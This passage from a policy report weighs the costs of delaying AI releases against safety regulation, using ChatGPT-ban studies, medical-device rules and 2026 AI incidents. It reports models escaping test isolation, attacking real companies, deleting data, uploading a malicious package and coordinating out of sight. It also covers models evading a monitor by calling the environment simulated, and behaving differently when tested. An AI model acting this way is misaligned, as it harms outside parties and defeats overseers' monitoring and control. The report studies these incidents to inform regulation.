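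Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, comparing 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured productivity by new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes. Italian programmers' productivity fell by 6.4% while they had no access to ChatGPT. They also took up fewer new programming languages, and they reviewed and discussed each other's work more once access returned. Beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

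The length of the studies probably explains much of the disagreement. A programmer can fill four days with work that needs no help, and the four days after the ban led up to the Easter weekend. Over four months, the loss of help has time to affect finished code, but so do other differences between Italy and its neighbours. The ban also did not cut off all AI help. Searches for tools that hide a user's location jumped in Italy, and GitHub Copilot, an assistant made for programming, stayed available. Both studies may therefore understate the effect of a complete loss of access.

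If Bonabi and colleagues are right, a programmer would lose about three days' work to a 71-day delay like the one for Claude 3 Opus (6.4% of roughly 50 working days). That is probably too high for Claude 3 Opus, since Europeans could use other chatbots in the meantime. The estimate is also for the tools of 2023. Current models can do far more of a programmer's job, so a similar wait for all of them would mean much more lost work.

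### Releases that companies held back themselves

Some of the longest recent delays were not caused by safety laws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking software than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

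The gap of about two months shows that a company will sometimes delay a valuable product when no law requires it, and that it can serve some customers while others wait. The gap doesn't show how long the safety work took, because Anthropic may have built the safeguards while improving the model, and companies sometimes limit a release for lack of computing power. Fable 5 was also a different model from the one Anthropic had restricted in April, so the two months don't measure one product's delay.

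The gap also does not show how much harm the restriction prevented. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Nobody can observe the attacks that would have followed an open release of Mythos in April. A law requiring the same restriction would affect only developers that would otherwise have released such a model to everyone.

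GovAI lists OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as other models that only selected organisations could use. It doesn't include these releases in its count of delays, so its finding of no delays in early 2026 covers only publicly released models. It reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and the restricted version of Mythos, and suggests that US national security policy may now limit European access more than EU regulation does. The EU gained access to Anthropic's most powerful model in September 2026, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

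### What American laws and bills would require

Congress has not passed a general safety law for AI models, so the American requirements come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They must also publish a report summarising their risk assessment when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

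Neither state reviews a model before release. A developer must have its assessment ready by launch but chooses the launch date, as under the EU's rules for models. There seems to be no published estimate of how much time the California law adds, and GovAI's method would not detect a delay to the American launch itself.

The proposals in Washington would go further. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

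Both provisions favour speed. Licences could keep out incompetent or compliant evaluators, but a shortage of licensed ones would create a queue, as happened with Europe's notified bodies. The court requirement makes the public, rather than the maker as in premarket approval, bear the consequences of uncertainty about safety, because the model would stay on the market while the government tried to prove its case. That would avoid most delays to harmless models, but it would work badly when evaluators suspect a danger they can't yet prove. Anthropic has an interest in that choice because it would have to follow the law it was drafting.

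The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording will matter because California's law is the main American rule in force that requires developers to publish a risk assessment when they release a model.

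## Whether the evidence carries over to AI

California's law assumes that a developer can identify a model's main risks by the day it releases the model. Makers of pumps and brakes can usually do that for their products, and the argument for stricter AI rules borrows from their experience. It goes roughly like this:

1. Lawmakers can say what an AI system must or must not do before anyone designs it.
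2. Somebody can check before release that the system complies.
3. Faults cost more to fix after release.
4. Lawsuits and bad publicity alone don't make developers careful enough.
5. The harm that a rule prevents outweighs the cost of the delay.

The argument can still hold if one of these claims is weak, but the rule may have to change. For example, if nobody can check a model reliably before release, lawmakers could rely more on safeguards during use.

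### Writing the requirement before the design

A brake engineer can write the requirement "prevent unintended deceleration" before any code exists. Becker and colleagues could list 201 driving situations for their brakes because a brake has one function and people have driven cars for over a century.

A general-purpose model gets most of its abilities from training. Its developer finds out afterwards what it can do, and customers then use it in ways the developer didn't plan. OpenAI's Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much testing came before. Misalignment here means a model acting against what its developer or user intended.

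Some of the information needed for ISO 26262's ratings is missing for AI. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, severity is fairly easy to judge, but exposure is not. Anthropic built a test to provoke such break-ins, but it doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke them arise in ordinary use.

Some requirements can still be stated without understanding how a model works, such as that it stay out of computers it has no permission to use. Listing the situations in which it might break that rule is harder. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted systems. When its models faced that situation, they attacked real companies.

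Rules about a model's surroundings resemble the rules for pumps. "Cut the test computer off from the internet" is as definite as "sound an alarm when the tube is blocked", and Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented the attacks. AI with a single purpose, such as dosing software, also fits the older pattern. The Collingridge dilemma is therefore most serious for general-purpose models, and the evidence from medical devices transfers best to AI that is part of a medical device.

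### Checking a model before release

Anthropic's models attacked outside systems in four incidents, all during hacking tests that the company runs before release. In each test, a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve hidden text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's setup error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

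Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into other people's systems.

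Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company has since built tests that imitate the incidents. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to get out of its isolated computer |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

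A regulator could use figures like these to fail Mythos 5 and pass its successor, but it is unclear what a pass would mean. The automated tester tries hard to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something harmful, it correctly described the situation as a simulation in its written reasoning. Models may also learn to behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the rates too low.

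Many of the most alarming findings about AI come from staged experiments, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Researchers give a model a goal, then add conflicting instructions or a threat to shut it down. The results show what a model can do under pressure, but a premarket reviewer also needs to know how often it will do so. Unlike a brake, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

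Outside checks are at an early stage. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative,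 to keep it from helping rivals, so readers can't judge for themselves.

A government reviewer with legal powers could get access to the secret evidence, as the FDA does when it reads confidential applications. Those powers wouldn't solve METR's other difficulty, that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A 510(k) reviewer can at least interpret the evidence on a new pump by comparing it with an old one.

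Checks tied to the release date also miss harm that occurs before release. OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 came mainly from a research model that the company never planned to release, and Anthropic's incidents happened during tests, with the usual safeguards off. A law that only demanded more hacking tests before release would have produced more runs like these. To prevent such harm, a rule would have to cover how developers train and test models as well as when they may sell them.

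### Retraining, patches and filters

A developer can often deal with a fault after training by adding a filter, a separate program that reads requests or actions and blocks the dangerous ones. This is the closest AI equivalent of the carmaker's overnight update. Anthropic ran its filters on the records of its three main incidents to see what they would have caught.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
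|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filter sold with Claude Fable 5 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Filter on single actions in Anthropic's coding tool | 66% of actions denied | 55% | 7% |
| Monitor that reads records afterwards | missed | caught | caught |

The monitor missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when that reasoning was included and about 50% when it was left out.

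Late fixes can take little effort and still work fairly well, as Menzies and colleagues found for ordinary software. But a filter added as a late fix keeps blocking legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't use its hacking filters in security tests because they would stop so much of the work, and they also obstruct honest security researchers. A filter also doesn't change the model itself. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, the model often reacted to a block by trying a similar action.

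Changing the model's tendencies requires more training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as an impossible task where the only rewarded response was to stop. The version trained without these tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, which it now calls a mistake.

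A later experiment suggests how much difference the tasks could have made. Starting from a point midway through Mythos 5's training, Anthropic trained a new version with a wider set of these tasks. It scored the models from 1 to 10 on how far they twisted evidence to justify an action, with 10 the worst. The average was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new version.

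This is good support for early work, because the extra tasks would have fitted into training that was already going to happen. It is weaker support for a mandate. When Anthropic made its choice, it had little evidence that the tasks worked and some sign that they made the model put less effort into its work, so a rule written that spring would have had little basis for requiring them.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what it costs to fix the same fault before and after a model's release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs, but not for how long. The newsletter thezvi quotes a journalist's report that training of the Astra model stopped for two weeks and that a larger run was still on hold.

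By the break-even calculation, a mandate certain to prevent the pause and its two weeks of rework would save time only if it added less than two weeks of work and waiting. The run on hold may be delayed far longer, but it was also waiting for new safeguards that OpenAI might have wanted anyway.

These comparisons assume the developer keeps control of the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, its developer can't add a filter to their copies or recall them. For these models, the case for early requirements doesn't depend on a cost ratio, because a late fix may be impossible.

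### What the 2026 incidents show about liability and reputation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents searched other companies' systems for the answers. They shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's software store.

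An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who handled an outage in early July didn't know what this meant, and testing resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from about 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

Other cases took longer to come out. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 on a public page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

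By Shavell's reasoning, liability will be weak in cases like these, because few victims would sue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an extreme case. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the posts. A lawsuit over an abandoned wiki is hard to imagine, although the same behaviour on a busier site could do real damage.

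Liability should work better for customers. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that a released model erased users' files and whole databases. The users knew what they had lost and whose product had deleted it. The largest developers can also pay for most accidents, though a start-up that built a product on the same model might not be able to.

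Reputation clearly had some effect. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic urged other developers to search their records too. OpenAI followed the wiki report with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for publishing such cases. But this pressure built up only after the harm, and largely because someone outside had found it. A rule would be meant to change decisions like the one Anthropic made before release, when it weighed a small drop in alignment scores against a model that its staff liked better and chose the more usable model.

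The incidents are evidence that liability and reputation leave gaps, but they don't show how often AI systems misbehave, because nobody publishes an industry-wide total to divide them by. Anthropic has released part of that total. It first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 records. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found four, or one per 120 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of records from safer work.

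Neither search covered ordinary use by customers. OpenAI's list of 19 doesn't include a total from which to calculate a rate, and it will probably grow as the company looks harder, as reports to the FDA did when more people had to file them. OpenAI could publish a rate for some of its own work because, according to AINews, an OpenAI model reads the complete record of each monitored agent session and grades it for severity within 30 minutes.

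### Delay, irreversible harm and rivals

The best argument for accepting delay is that some harm can't be undone. Once criminals have copied medical records, for example, no one can make them private again. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If a later incident did permanent damage on a large scale, a recall would come too late to undo it.

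Delaying deployment helps only if somebody learns something during the delay. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models an activity whose side effects become clear only after it has started, when stopping it is costly. General-purpose AI seems to partly fit this description. Three more months of audits might not have revealed what Mythos 5 would do with an open internet connection, because nobody was testing for it.

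Users, however, lose benefits when AI products are blocked or delayed. Italy's ChatGPT ban seems to have reduced programmers' output, and patients lose out if an AI that could have caught a tumour waits a year for approval. These losses are hard to see because we can't identify who would have benefited from a product that wasn't available.

A rule may also bind only some developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay costs €150 million, and that the safety work done in those months cuts the chance of a €10 billion accident by three percentage points. That reduction is worth €300 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But if rivals the rule does not cover sell similar models, some of the harm prevented will happen anyway. If they would cause 60% of it, the benefit drops to €120 million, which is less than the delay costs.

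This helps explain why the leading developers asked for a slowdown together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a temporary pause in developing the most advanced models. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). Other AI executives warned that a slowdown could help the leading companies secure their dominance. Both sides have a point, because a firm that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, while a pause for everyone protects the firms already ahead.

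The evidence from medical devices does not settle the question either. In Rogers's study, lighter review looked safe for established device types but riskier for young ones. General-purpose AI models are only a few years old, so the finding for young types is the relevant one, and it does not support light rules on safety grounds. But lighter review also increased innovation most for young types, so strict rules would probably hold back innovation more in AI than in established technologies. The comparison is also limited because all of these devices had a defined purpose, unlike a general-purpose model.

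### Review that loosens with experience

A regulator has options between a full review before release and no review. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model a product whose value is uncertain. The firm pays for experiments, then decides whether to drop the product or introduce it. People keep learning about the product once it is in use, and enough bad news leads to its withdrawal. The regulator can use approval, withdrawal and liability to bring the firm's choices closer to what is best for society.

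Henry and colleagues conclude that a regulator that uses approval should apply it leniently. They argue that the law should shield firms from liability when their activity greatly benefits other people, so that liability doesn't deter it. Liability is useful for limiting excessive experimentation when those benefits are small.

The power to withdraw a product can justify easier approval. In an invented example, a product has a 40% chance of being good and bringing society €10 million a year for ten years. If it is bad, it costs society the same amount each year.

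| Situation | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Approval is permanent | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −€20 million |
| The regulator withdraws a bad product after one year | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 = +€34 million |
| The same, but a bad product does €200 million of lasting damage in that year | 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −€80 million |

For AI, lenient approval makes more sense where a developer can switch a service off and repair the damage, and stricter approval for downloadable models and for abilities that could do permanent harm.

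The model has a single date of introduction, but a regulator can also loosen its supervision in steps. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicine. Nolla Health announced on 5 October 2026 that the state had authorised its pilot (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The AI can issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision.

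| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot lasts a year, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), so it has no results yet. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

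The design answers the objection about delay quite well, because patients get the product from the first day and the regulator's information comes from real use. But it can miss rare harms. If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of appearing by then. Missing such a reaction may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild, but it would not be for heart drugs.

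Staged review is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Results from 500 acne patients can help predict results in the next 500 because the patients are similar, but watching 500 people draft letters with a model reveals almost nothing about how it behaves in a 30-hour hacking exercise. A developer would have to widen access one use at a time, starting with uses where mistakes are easy to reverse.

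Evidence about an older model also may not apply to a new one. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 4.8 took a severely harmful action in 39% of runs and Mythos 5 did so in 82%. A regulator that had relaxed its supervision because the older model behaved tolerably would have done so at the wrong time. Supervision would therefore need to tighten again after a major retraining, with some allowance for small updates like those the FDA agrees to in advance.

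### Firm size and the timing of standards

Lighter paperwork for small firms, which the AI Act already allows, would partly address the complaint that rules entrench the leaders. But a firm's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is. Four engineers can adapt a powerful downloadable model for hacking, and they could never pay for the damage, so Shavell's theory implies that regulating them matters more than regulating a rich company.

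It makes more sense to base the paperwork on the size of the firm and the safety tests on what the model can do and how many people it could affect. Government-funded test facilities could cover much of a small firm's testing costs without lowering the standard. Rogers's proposal that small device makers carry liability insurance could also apply to small AI firms, but insurers would struggle to price it while the rate of incidents is unknown.

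Publishing standards well before the deadline would reduce the kind of delay that Stern measured and help avoid postponements like the AI Act's. In AI, however, a standard published early can become outdated. A list of required tests from the start of 2026 would probably have left out the exercise that Anthropic added after its models attacked real companies, so a developer could have passed every test on the list without doing that exercise.

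Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting early the requirements that don't depend on predicting how a model will fail, such as isolated test computers, complete records and deadlines for reporting incidents. After the incidents, Anthropic set conditions for outside partners that run its unreleased models without the hacking filters. A standards body could adopt similar conditions now and add new tests as companies report new failures, giving developers a fixed period to adopt each test.
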